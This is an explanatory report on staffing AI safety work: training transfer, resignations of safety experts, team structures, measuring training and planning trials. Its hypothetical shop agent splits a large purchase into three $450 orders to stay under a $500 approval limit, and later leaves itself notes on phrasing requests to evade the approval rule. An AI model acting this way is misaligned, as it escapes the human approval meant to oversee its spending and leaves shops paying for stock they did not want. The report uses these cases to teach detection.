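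Outside fellows can't replace a company's own safety staff. OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Whatever the reason for the timing, a fellow who has no access to internal systems and leaves in February can't check a model before its release or join an emergency roster.

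More fellowships for beginners may not add many staff, because junior jobs and supervisors are scarce. Schemes that bring in experienced people from other fields are more likely to add staff, provided they don't mainly attract people who already work on safety in government or at non-profits. A company that can't afford its own scheme could ask independent programmes to tell applicants on their waiting lists about its vacancies. At MATS in summer 2026, this would have reached 63 people whom a mentor's group had judged worth ranking.

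## Why trained staff may not use what they know

A company that trains staff or hires people who already have the skills still has to make it possible for them to use those skills. Baldwin grouped the influences on whether people apply their training at work into the trainee's ability and motivation, the design of the training, and the work environment. The work environment includes support from managers and colleagues and opportunities to use what the course taught. A trainer can improve the course but depends on the company to change the work environment.

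### A fault two days before launch

One of the shop company's evaluation engineers learned on the test-plan course to look for an agent that splits a large purchase to stay below an approval limit. At the shop, any order above $500 needs a person's approval. Two days before a new version of the stock-ordering agent goes live, she reads its practice orders and finds three for $450 each, to the same supplier, within ten minutes. The agent may be avoiding the limit, or the shop may have needed three deliveries. She would need about two days to find out.

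The course has worked, since she noticed the orders. What happens next depends on her workplace.

Skills fade without use. She noticed the orders partly because she had written two real test plans since the course. The company can give every engineer a chance to practise by assigning each of them a real test plan to write within a fortnight.

Her manager's expectations also affect whether she speaks up. If the manager only asks whether testing will finish on time, she will be reluctant to mention three odd orders that may turn out to be innocent. Mentioning them is easy if the manager asks every week for the worst thing found in testing.

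The schedule may also leave her no time to investigate. If other tests fill every hour until Thursday, she would have to work in the evenings or skip one of them. A launch plan with two empty days at the end would give her the time.

Staff who find a safety problem need a way to act on it. An employee probably shouldn't be able to cancel a launch alone, but the company could have a rule that, for example, any unexplained breach of a spending limit puts the release on hold until the head of product decides in writing whether to proceed. Without such a rule, the employee can only try to persuade people who want to launch.

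A hazard has to get through all of these steps before anyone fixes it:

share of hazards fixed = share noticed × share of those reported × share of those investigated × share of those acted on

Suppose training doubles the share of hazards that engineers notice from 40% to 80%, but the company drops half of the remaining hazards at each of three later steps. It then fixes 10% of all hazards instead of 5%. If it dropped only one in ten at each later step, it would fix 58% with the training and 29% without it. With these made-up numbers, improving the workplace so that fewer hazards are dropped achieves more than training alone.

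### How much the workplace matters

Evidence on the size of these effects comes from outside AI. *An Analysis of the Factors Affecting Training Transfer within the Work Environment* is a meta-analysis of 34 studies. It covers nine influences on transfer, including support from supervisors and colleagues, constraints on the task, and how often people use the skill. Relapse prevention, which prepares trainees for situations where they are likely to slip back into old habits, had the strongest correlation with transfer, at 0.65. At the end of the test-plan course, for example, each engineer could write down what they will do if they find a serious fault in the last week before a launch.

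A correlation of 0.65 is large. By the conversion used earlier for hiring methods, in about 73% of random pairs of trainees, the one with more of this preparation would also use the training more. But the correlation may overstate the effect of the preparation, because some of the studies relied on trainees' own reports of what they did at work, and companies that prepare people for setbacks may also support them better in other ways. Grossman (2011) reviewed the same field and warns that its findings are sometimes inconsistent, which makes it hard for a company to tell which factors matter most.

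*Implementation of an ergonomics intervention in a Swedish flight baggage handling company* evaluated a programme that taught airport staff to protect their bodies, partly by using devices that help with loading. Asked why they had not used their new skills, 34% cited the lack of an explicit policy on when and how to use the devices, and 26% cited a lack of support from managers. Staff also had few opportunities to practise during their regular work. Managers, however, thought they were good at giving support and feedback, although they admitted that it varied with events such as lay-offs.

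An engineer under pressure to launch is in a similar position to a baggage handler with a plane to load, though testing AI agents is very different work from lifting suitcases. The shop company should therefore ask engineers, as well as their managers, whether the engineers have time and support for safety checks. A written rule about split orders would cost almost nothing.

### What practitioners described in 2019

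Early responsible AI work in industry lacked most of these conditions. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did this work outside their official role. The other 15 had official responsible AI roles; eight had joined from outside the organisation and seven had moved from other jobs within it. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI alone.

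Volunteers used their skills in their own time. They had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews, and some risked their promotion. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

Most of the interviewees also lacked a good way to measure what their work achieved. Employers most often judged them on work that brought in revenue, and those in product teams had to describe their results as clicks or new users. Some argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. The shop company's engineer could make the same argument on Tuesday, since a two-day delay would probably cost less than compensating fifty shops for stock they did not want.

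Authority depended heavily on rank, and several people said their seniority was why colleagues listened to their concerns. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but struggled to get managers and the team to discuss them. A training course would not have helped, because the data scientist had already spotted the problems.

The researchers later presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed a fictional company with these problems. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto that other considerations could not override. They also saw that such measures depend on each other. For instance, an open staff meeting is of little use if people fear punishment for speaking.

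An absolute veto for every employee would let one mistaken person block a harmless product indefinitely. The shop company could instead let any evaluation engineer stop a launch for 48 hours, after which someone outside the product team would decide whether to launch. That would give the engineer just enough time to investigate the three orders.

These interviews took place three years before ChatGPT's release, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also found participants through recommendations and left out people who only did research, so 11 in 26 is not an estimate of the industry-wide rate.

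### What advocates described in 2025

A later study found more formal rules but much of the same unpaid persuasion. For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 self-described advocates for responsible AI (RAI), all but two of them at large technology companies. Only eight had RAI in their job description. Six others volunteered formally, for example by training product teams, and the remaining eight raised the subject when it came up in their ordinary work. The two studies recruited different kinds of people, so these proportions do not show that the situation had got worse since 2019.

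The clearest improvement was in authority. Some companies now had policies and review committees, and one participant described a committee that set a minimum standard products had to meet before shipping. With such policies, advocates had less need to argue that the work mattered at all. But a general policy can't specify what a particular product needs, so they still had to show colleagues how it applied.

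Duran and colleagues identified 14 strategies for doing so. One researcher avoided the term "responsible AI" with product staff and talked about good design for users instead. Another preferred to spend an afternoon writing a page for one team, because the company-wide guidance only produced more questions. A third found that managers needed something tangible to take to the next meeting, such as a one-page summary. The shop company's engineer might do best to send the head of product the three orders and their total of $1,350, and ask who pays if the shop didn't want the goods.

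None of the participants had formal training in negotiation, so it would be useful to add practice in conversations like this to a technical course. Practice would not remove the strain of repeatedly being refused staff and money, which participants described as exhausting, especially when leaders praised their work in public but left it out of the company's targets. One participant had begun to work mostly with colleagues who already cared. This is a sensible way to save energy, but it may mean less help for the teams that most need it.

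Sixteen of the participants worked at the same company as two of the researchers, which probably made them more candid. Still, the study relies on participants' own accounts, and the researchers did not check whether any strategy changed a product. It is therefore weak evidence about which strategies work best, though it is good evidence that people with safety knowledge must still persuade others.

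### When experts leave

Some people give up trying to change a company and resign. Several of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organisations within a year, though the researchers did not establish why.

In February 2026, two researchers at frontier developers publicly explained why they had resigned. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News. Users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship problems, and Hitzig argued that a business built on this material would have an incentive to influence them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News but had previously said it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue.

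Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, gave broader reasons for leaving. In his resignation letter, he warned that the world was "in peril" and suggested that it was hard to let values truly guide what an organisation does. According to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*, he saw the danger in a series of connected crises, and planned to move back to the UK and work on poetry. Giving him more time or authority at work might not have kept him at the company.

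Reorganisations can also break up expertise, even if nobody resigns. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the same month that OpenAI had moved the mission alignment team's seven employees to other teams. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* said the members were doing similar work in their new posts, but could not say where those posts were. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist, then left in July after almost nine years at the company. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) reports that he thought he could work on safe AI from outside a frontier developer.

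OpenAI later lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026).

The closest example of the launch deadline problem is David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches, wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, and that frontier developers should plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear power plants do. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits*, OpenAI replied that it pauses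 training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That week it had also scrapped a model's release after its researchers raised safety concerns.

Robinson knew the launch process well, so his account should be taken seriously. But satisfied employees rarely write publicly about why they stay, and some people leave for reasons unrelated to safety. Resignations are therefore a poor measure of how often companies ignore their experts, though they do show that a company can lose several experienced people in a short time.

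### Keeping what they know

When an expert leaves a company, much of their work stays behind. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, Sharma had helped put defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into production and written an early safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic still has the software and the document. But any company may lose the reasoning behind such work when an expert leaves, such as why a filter blocks at one threshold and not another, or which alternatives failed.

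The shop company can keep some of this knowledge by writing a short record of each important decision. If the engineer's investigation leads the company to count all orders to one supplier within an hour towards the $500 limit, she could note why she chose an hour, what else she tried and what would make her change it. Without that record, her successor may see only that the rule annoys customers and delete it.

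Instructions for recurring tasks also need testing. A colleague who has never restored the agent's order records could try to do it from the written guide while the expert watches silently. Every question the colleague has to ask points to something missing from the guide.

Sharing the work protects knowledge that is hard to write down, such as a sense of which warnings are false alarms. If only one person understands the payment tests and has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, the company has a 20% chance of losing that knowledge. If two people understand the tests and each has a 20% chance of leaving, independently of the other, the chance of losing both is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But people often leave for the same reason or follow a colleague. If one person's departure raises the other's chance of leaving to 50%, the chance of losing both is 10% (0.2 × 0.5). It therefore helps if the two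 have different managers and work on different projects for part of the week.

Succession planning also prepares someone to take over the role, including its authority. OpenAI had experienced people available when Heidecke left. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams there, became interim head of safety systems. Heidecke had also worked at the company for three years before taking over from Lilian Weng.

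A deputy at the shop company could chair every third release meeting, so that the head of product is already used to hearing "not yet" from them. A handover document can't transfer this trust, which takes time to build, or a person's willingness to object. If an expert resigned because nobody acted on their findings, even a well-prepared successor will face the same problem.

### A central team or specialists in product teams

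Where a company places its safety specialists affects what they learn and how freely they can object. It can group them in a central team that has its own head and reviews other teams' products, or embed each one in a product team.

OpenAI moved some way towards integration when it reorganised in July 2026. Its safety teams still exist but now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. In a memo quoted by PYMNTS, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. He also wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

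This is a good argument, because a team that first sees a model just before launch can't easily change how colleagues built it. Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* makes a similar point about who can push back when the safest decision conflicts with a release.

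Outsiders can find it hard even to establish what has changed. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this in a statement to ETV Bharat, published in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

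The table compares the likely effects at the shop company. These effects are inferences from how each arrangement works, because the interviews and press reports do not measure them.

| | Central safety team | Specialist who reports to a product manager |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from other specialists | Easy, because they work together and see faults across products | Hard, unless the company arranges regular meetings |
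| Learning about the product | Slow, and often late | Fast, because the specialist hears about features as they begin |
| What product engineers learn | Mostly what reviews and courses teach them | More, through daily questions and shared work |
| Independence | Stronger, if the head of safety can delay a launch | Weaker, because the product manager controls pay and promotion |
| Main danger | Product teams treat safety as somebody else's job | The specialist becomes an extra engineer for the launch |

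An embedded engineer would have heard about the stock-ordering feature in the first week and might have tested for split orders a month before launch. But the manager who wants to launch on Thursday would write her next performance review. In a central team she could object with less risk to her career, but she might not see the practice orders until Tuesday.

The shop company could get much of both benefits by having her work in one team and report to another. She would sit with the product team, while the head of safety set her pay and reviewed her work. She would spend one afternoon a week with the other evaluation engineers, and any dispute about a launch would go to an executive outside the product team. After nine months she could swap with a colleague. This would help keep them from becoming too attached to one product, and two people would understand each set of tests.

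This arrangement has drawbacks. Two people would be asking for her time, and the head of safety would see less of her daily work than the product manager does. It also requires several specialists. A company with only one would probably do better to place that person in the riskiest product team, with a direct line to the chief executive.

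## Measuring the results and choosing an approach

Once the shop company has trained its engineers and given its specialists the power to delay a launch, the chief executive will want to know whether the agent has become any safer. The answer depends on what the company measures. In 1959, the American professor Donald Kirkpatrick brought to a wide audience a framework that judges training at four levels:

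| Level | What it asks | A measure for the test-plan course |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did people find the training useful? | Share of engineers who say the exercises resembled their work |
| Learning | Can they do something new? | Serious hazards they find in the design of an agent they have not seen |
| Behaviour | Do they do it at work? | Share of real test plans, three months later, that cover split orders |
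| Results | Does it reduce harm? | Share of serious faults that staff catch before release |

The measures lower in the table are closer to what the company cares about, but harder to interpret. If engineers find more hazards at the end of a one-day course than at the start, the course is a likely cause. If fewer faults reach customers over a year, the cause could also be a better model, simpler features or luck.

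The last measure also takes patience:

share caught = faults caught before release ÷ (faults caught before release + faults found afterwards)

If staff catch 18 serious faults before a release and customers find 6 more afterwards, staff caught 75% of the serious faults found so far. Every new release looks good at first because customers haven't had time to find faults. The company should therefore compare releases at the same age, such as six months after launch.

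Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Arthur and colleagues found a larger effect on learning than on behaviour in the workplace studies that measured both. Participants' reactions are mostly useful for improving the course, for instance by showing which exercises participants found boring.

### Counting hazards in an unseen design

*Farsight* (2024) gives a good example of the learning measure. It tests a tool, also called Farsight, that shows people the possible harms of an AI feature while they build it. The researchers recruited 42 people at Google and gave them ten minutes to list, without help, the harms that an email summariser could cause. Participants then used one of three aids to assess a system that detects toxic text: Farsight, a lighter version of it, or a written guide based on existing resources. Finally, they had ten minutes to list the harms of an article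 summariser, again without help. This was similar to the email summariser but different enough that they couldn't just repeat their answers.

On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms on the last task than on the first, users of the lighter version listed 3.00 more, and those with the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. Most studies of such aids test people only while they have the aid, so this is useful evidence that people can learn from one. But the last task came in the same session, so the gain may not have lasted.

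A longer list of harms isn't necessarily a better one. Seven raters judged the harms' likelihood and severity, with three raters for each harm, and they barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The study found no change in average severity, but the ratings were noisy enough that it could easily have missed one.

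Nahar and colleagues also pointed out that people can write down much the same harm several times, so they focused on how many different categories of harm each person found. The shop company could ask experienced colleagues to agree beforehand on the serious hazards in each test design, then have two people mark the same ten answers separately. If their marks often differ, the company should fix the marking guide before it tests anyone.

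### Completion rates and confidence

A completion rate shows how many people finished the course, which is worth knowing if the law or a customer requires the training. It is a poor measure of skill, as Ho and colleagues found with compulsory security courses.

Engineers can overestimate or underestimate their skill after training. One who enjoyed a workshop may feel like an expert, while one who has learned how many ways an agent can lose money may feel less competent than before, despite having improved. A simple check is to ask engineers, before they see their marks, how many of the hazards they think they found. An engineer who found three of eight hazards but guessed seven needs different help from one who found three and guessed correctly.

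According to Deng and colleagues, good documentation of model tests now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets, which has helped sustain tedious work that once depended on goodwill. But targets can also make a measure less reliable. A target for completed courses would be riskier, because the easiest way to meet it is to make courses shorter and tests easier.

### When more reports are good news

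Suppose staff at the shop company used to report 20 faults a quarter and now report 30. A manager could conclude that the agent is getting worse, but the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = faults × share of faults that staff notice and report

If the agent used to have 100 faults and staff reported 20% of them, the company received 20 reports. If it now has 60 faults and staff report half of them, the company receives 30. Reports have risen by 50% even though the agent has 40% fewer faults.

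The company can estimate the total number of faults by planting some of its own. It might plant ten harmless ones each quarter, such as a duplicate order to a fake supplier. If staff report five of the ten, they probably report about half of the real ones too, so if they report 30 real faults, the company can estimate that there are about 60. With only ten planted faults, the true reporting rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%, so the company should look at the trend over several quarters. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones.

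Other signs help to show whether a rise in reports comes from better reporting or a worse product. More reports of near misses are probably good news if fewer customers are losing money, but a rise in reports is probably bad news if refunds and complaints are rising too. A sudden fall in reports after a manager has shouted at someone for raising a problem is also bad news, even if it looks like an improvement.

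Public incident counts have the same weakness. The collection that Tang and colleagues used for RiskLens has 346 incidents from its first 18 months, up to October 2024, and 1,688 newly documented ones from the next 20 months. AI may have caused more harm in the later period, but a change in how people find and record incidents could also have caused the increase.

### What evaluations of responsible AI tools measure

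A company choosing a checklist, workshop guide or software toolkit will want to know whether it makes products safer. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined how researchers and companies had tested such tools. In late 2022 they found 243 tools, excluded those that did not fit their definition, and picked 27 that covered a wide range of types and stages of development. They then analysed 37 publications about these tools.

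Most of the evaluations concerned usability, meaning how easily people could use the tool. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as whether using the tool causes the intended change. Workshops were the most common method. Some publications offered only a worked example or the developers' own experience.

Usability matters, because nobody benefits from a tool that engineers abandon after ten minutes. But making a tool easy to use can conflict with improving how engineers work. Designers often wanted their tool to fit into engineers' existing routines, even though they built it because those routines were inadequate. A checklist that takes thirty seconds and never delays a launch would do very well in a usability study, even if it did not improve safety.

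The tests also left out much of working life. Participants usually worked alone, often on public datasets such as records from the 1994 US census, and did not have to persuade a manager to act on what they found. A tool that does well in these tests can therefore still fail to change what a company does.

Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety, so four in 37 is not an estimate for all such tools. Companies may also have done better evaluations that they never published, but a buyer can use only what is public.

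They recommend writing down a theory of change, a chain of statements about how the tool should lead to the result. For the shop company's hazard checklist, the chain might be:

1. Engineers use the checklist when they write a test plan.
2. Their plans then include hazards they would otherwise have missed.
3. The team runs those tests and fixes what fails.
4. Fewer bad orders reach customers.

The company can measure each link. If plans improve but nobody has time to run the extra tests, a better checklist won't help.

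Evaluations since then have improved somewhat. The Farsight researchers tested people after taking the tool away, and Nahar and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and followed up two months later. Everyone in the second study did the part without stories first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the later part, but this applied equally to both groups.

Evidence about finished products is still rare. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review of tools for particular roles and stages of development, repeats an earlier conclusion that the field lacks empirically proven methods. Deng and colleagues found hardly any controlled experiments and call for researchers to test interventions inside companies and follow them over time. In the newest of these studies, from November 2026, Tang and colleagues had a language model compare RiskLens's recommended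 incidents with those of a simpler system. The model chose RiskLens's in 86.2% of comparisons. This suggests the recommendations are relevant, but a company would still have to find out whether they change what it builds.

### How many people a trial needs

Measuring behaviour shows whether training works only if there is a comparison group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of one organisation for a year of simulated phishing emails with immediate feedback. Susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months, but the whole workforce took part, so some of the fall could have come from easier emails, staff turnover or warnings in the news. Ho and colleagues did compare trained and untrained staff, and the difference they found looks far smaller, at under two percentage points.

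The same study reports that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. Chance alone could produce this result, so it doesn't show that people learned. If every employee had a fixed 7% chance of falling for each of ten emails, about 71% of those who fell for one would not fall for a second.

A randomised trial deals with these problems, but it needs more people than most companies expect. Suppose 40% of engineers find a hazard planted in a design, and the shop company hopes that its course will raise this to 60%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when the course does nothing. The standard formula gives:

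people per group = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, the 0.84 to the 80% power, and 0.5 is the average of the two success rates. The company would need about 97 engineers who take the course and 97 who don't. Detecting a smaller effect requires far more people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, the company would need nearly 390 engineers in each group.

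Suppose the shop company has grown to 60 engineers. With 30 in each group, it would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the rise to 60%. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 75%.

A small trial can also exaggerate the effect of training. With 30 people in each group, a difference has to be at least about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 20 points, every significant result will therefore overstate it. A company that runs several small trials and publicises only the successful one will overestimate what its training achieves.

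### What a company with 60 engineers can do

The cheapest improvement is to give each engineer several cases and compare the average share of hazards they find. Eight cases per person are not as good as eight times as many people, because someone who finds the hazard in one case will probably do well in others. The calculation becomes:

people per group = 97 × [1 + (cases − 1) × r] ÷ cases

Here r measures how closely one person's results on different cases go together, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (the same result every time).

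| Cases per person | People per group if r = 0.2 | People per group if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 4 | 39 | 61 |
| 8 | 30 | 55 |
| 16 | 25 | 52 |

With eight cases and an r of 0.2, the company has just enough engineers. If each case takes half an hour, the test uses 240 hours of staff time, half as much as sending all 60 engineers on a one-day course. If r is 0.5, even 16 cases are not enough, and the company should also test everyone before the course so that it can allow for existing differences between people.

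The company can also stagger the start dates. It randomly divides the engineers into three groups of 20, which take the course in January, March and May. It tests everyone in December, February and April, with new cases each time. In February it can compare the January group with the 40 still waiting, and in April the 40 who have taken the course with the last 20. If a better testing tool arrives in March, all three groups benefit, so the company is less likely to credit the course with the improvement.

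Everyone gets the training in the end, which makes this easier to accept than leaving half the staff out. The main drawback is that the trial will underestimate the course's effect if the January group teaches the others what it learned.

The company could also pool its results with others. Four companies with 60 engineers each would have 240, more than the 194 that the simple trial requires. Each company should draw lots to decide which of its own engineers to train. If two companies trained everyone and the other two trained nobody, any difference might reflect which companies already had better engineers. Competitors probably won't share real faults, but they could agree on a set of invented agents and a common marking guide.

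A company that can't leave anyone untrained, even for two months, can compare two versions of the training instead. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) did this by randomly assigning more than 90 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, either with or without AI feedback. A trial like this can show whether feedback is worth adding, but not whether either version is better than no training.

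Whichever design it chooses, the company should write down beforehand what it will measure and whom it will count. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends defining who counts as enrolled, who has completed the trial and who is included in the analysis. This prevents a company from quietly excluding engineers who left halfway through. The paper also recommends listing possible harms in advance, such as loss of skill and over-reliance on AI, and reporting all of them for each group.

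None of this works for a team of three specialists. A company can only review their work closely, ideally with an outside expert who doesn't know which pieces predate the training.

### The approaches compared

The table compares the three kinds of training with hiring. The entries on evidence come from the studies in earlier sections, and most of the other entries are based on reasoning.

| | Needs-led training | Process-led training | Learner-led training | Hiring |
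|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A measured gap in skill | A step that staff must carry out | A question or interest | A task nobody inside can do or teach soon enough |
| Speed | Weeks to months | Days to weeks, if the procedure exists | Immediate start, uncertain finish | Often half a year or more, less for a contractor |
| Main cost | Analysing the gap and writing the course | Staff time at every launch, and delays | Protected time and mentors | Salary, recruitment and senior staff's time |
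| Who is reached | People with the gap | Everyone with a part in the procedure | Mostly people who already care | One person, plus anyone they teach |
| What the evidence shows | Training works fairly well in other workplaces; safety courses mostly have self-rated gains | Aids improve harm assessments; compulsory phishing courses achieve little | Interviews show how keen people learn; trials favour hints over ready answers | Good selection tests predict performance modestly; nobody has measured the effect on safety |
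| Typical failure | The product changes before the course is ready | People learn to complete the form | The people who most need it never start | The new hire has no authority, or leaves |

No single trial has compared all four approaches, so the evidence doesn't show how they rank. They also serve different purposes. For example, a company that hires an expert in payment security still has to teach its on-call engineers how to stop the agent.

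### Four questions for choosing

A company can choose an approach by asking how bad an error would be, how soon it needs the skill, how well anyone understands the task, and how many people must be able to do it. It should start with the first two questions, because the answers may mean limiting the product before anyone has learned the skill.

| Question | Answer | What it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
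| How bad would an error be? | Severe or lasting | A test on an unseen case before anyone does the task, and a second person to check the work | Evidence that completion alone shows little; otherwise reasoning |
| How soon does the company need the skill? | Sooner than staff could learn it | A borrowed expert, a limit on the product or a later launch | Reasoning |
| How well does anyone understand the task? | Someone can write down the steps | Process-led training, with help during the task | Short trials of aids for harm assessment; otherwise reasoning |
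| | Someone can recognise good work, but it takes judgement | Needs-led training with varied practice | Evidence from other workplaces |
| | Nobody can yet say what good work is | A small learner-led project, or an outside expert | Reasoning |
| How many people need it? | Most of the staff | A required session in working hours | Evidence that voluntary courses lose people; otherwise reasoning |
| | One or two | Hiring, or long mentoring | Reasoning |

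The number of people who need a skill and the time it takes to learn can favour different approaches. If forty people need a skill that takes years to learn, for example, the company can't hire forty experts. It could hire one and teach the others to recognise when they need that expert's help.

### A new legal duty

Suppose a law that takes effect in three months will require the shop company to tell a regulator within 72 hours whenever its agent makes an unauthorised payment above $1,000. Missing a report could lead to a fine and leave other shops exposed to the same fault. A lawyer can explain which payments count, so the steps are clear. About fifty engineers and support staff might be the first to notice such a payment, and ten duty engineers have to act on it.

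Process-led training fits best. The company adds a question about unauthorised payments to its incident form, and a "yes" automatically alerts the lawyer. The fifty staff attend a fifteen-minute session, and the duty engineers also do a drill before their next shift. A needs analysis would add little, since the duty is new to everyone. The trials of aids give some support for adding the question, though they concerned harm assessment. The case for the drill rests on reasoning rather than trials.

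The danger is that a company adopts the required documents and committees but carries on as before, which Deng and colleagues call symbolic compliance. They cite legal research showing that something similar happened when American employers set up personnel procedures in response to anti-discrimination law. To guard against this, the company could stage a fake payment at six on a Friday evening and time how long the lawyer takes to hear about it. It could also reread one in five closed incidents to see whether anyone should have reported them.

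### A new kind of agent risk

A support worker at the shop company notices that the stock-ordering agent has been leaving notes for itself in the order records. One note explains how to phrase a request so that the approval rule doesn't apply, and later runs of the agent have followed it. Nobody knows how common this is or how to test for it.

The agent is already live and can spend money, so the company should act before training anyone. It could stop the agent from reading old notes, or require a person to approve every order for a few weeks.

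It is too early for a course because nobody knows what to teach yet. Two curious engineers could spend six weeks on a mentored project, perhaps with a few days of an outside researcher's time. They would try to reproduce the behaviour, find out what triggers it and write a test for it. The trials of AI tutors suggest that the engineers will learn more if they do the difficult thinking themselves and use AI for criticism and routine code. The rest of this plan is based on reasoning rather than trial evidence.

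At the end, the company plants a harmful note in a copy of the system and gives the new test to a colleague who wasn't involved. If the colleague finds the note, the test is ready to teach and can become a half-day module for the evaluation engineers and a step in every launch. If the test works only when its inventors run it, they need more time.

### A missing research leader

A company that trains its own models has six junior safety researchers, and the person who led them has just resigned. The juniors can run experiments but have trouble judging which ones matter. A poor choice of leader could waste a year of their work and leave a serious risk unexamined.

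The company needs one person soon, with a skill that takes years to develop, so it should hire. Promoting a junior would be faster, but the hiring managers MATS interviewed considered research taste the hardest skill to develop. A fellowship would mostly bring in more people who need supervision. These are opinions from people with experience of the problem, so they are useful but weaker evidence than measurements.

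Research on hiring supports combining a structured interview with a work sample. The test of research taste described earlier could serve as the work sample, and candidates could then redesign the weakest proposal. The company could also ask a candidate's former junior colleagues what they learned from the candidate, although this suggestion is based on reasoning rather than research.

The search may take six months or more. In the meantime, the company could pay an outside researcher for a day a week to help the juniors choose between projects and to stop projects that aren't making progress. It should also give the most promising junior part of this work, so that the next departure does less damage.

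A company can't run a trial to show whether a single hire worked. After a year, though, it could mix the team's research plans from before and after the appointment, remove the dates and ask two outsiders which they would fund. It could also count how many of the team's findings led to a change in a model or a delayed release. If the later plans are clearly better but the findings changed nothing, the company should check whether the new leader has enough authority before concluding that it hired the wrong person.
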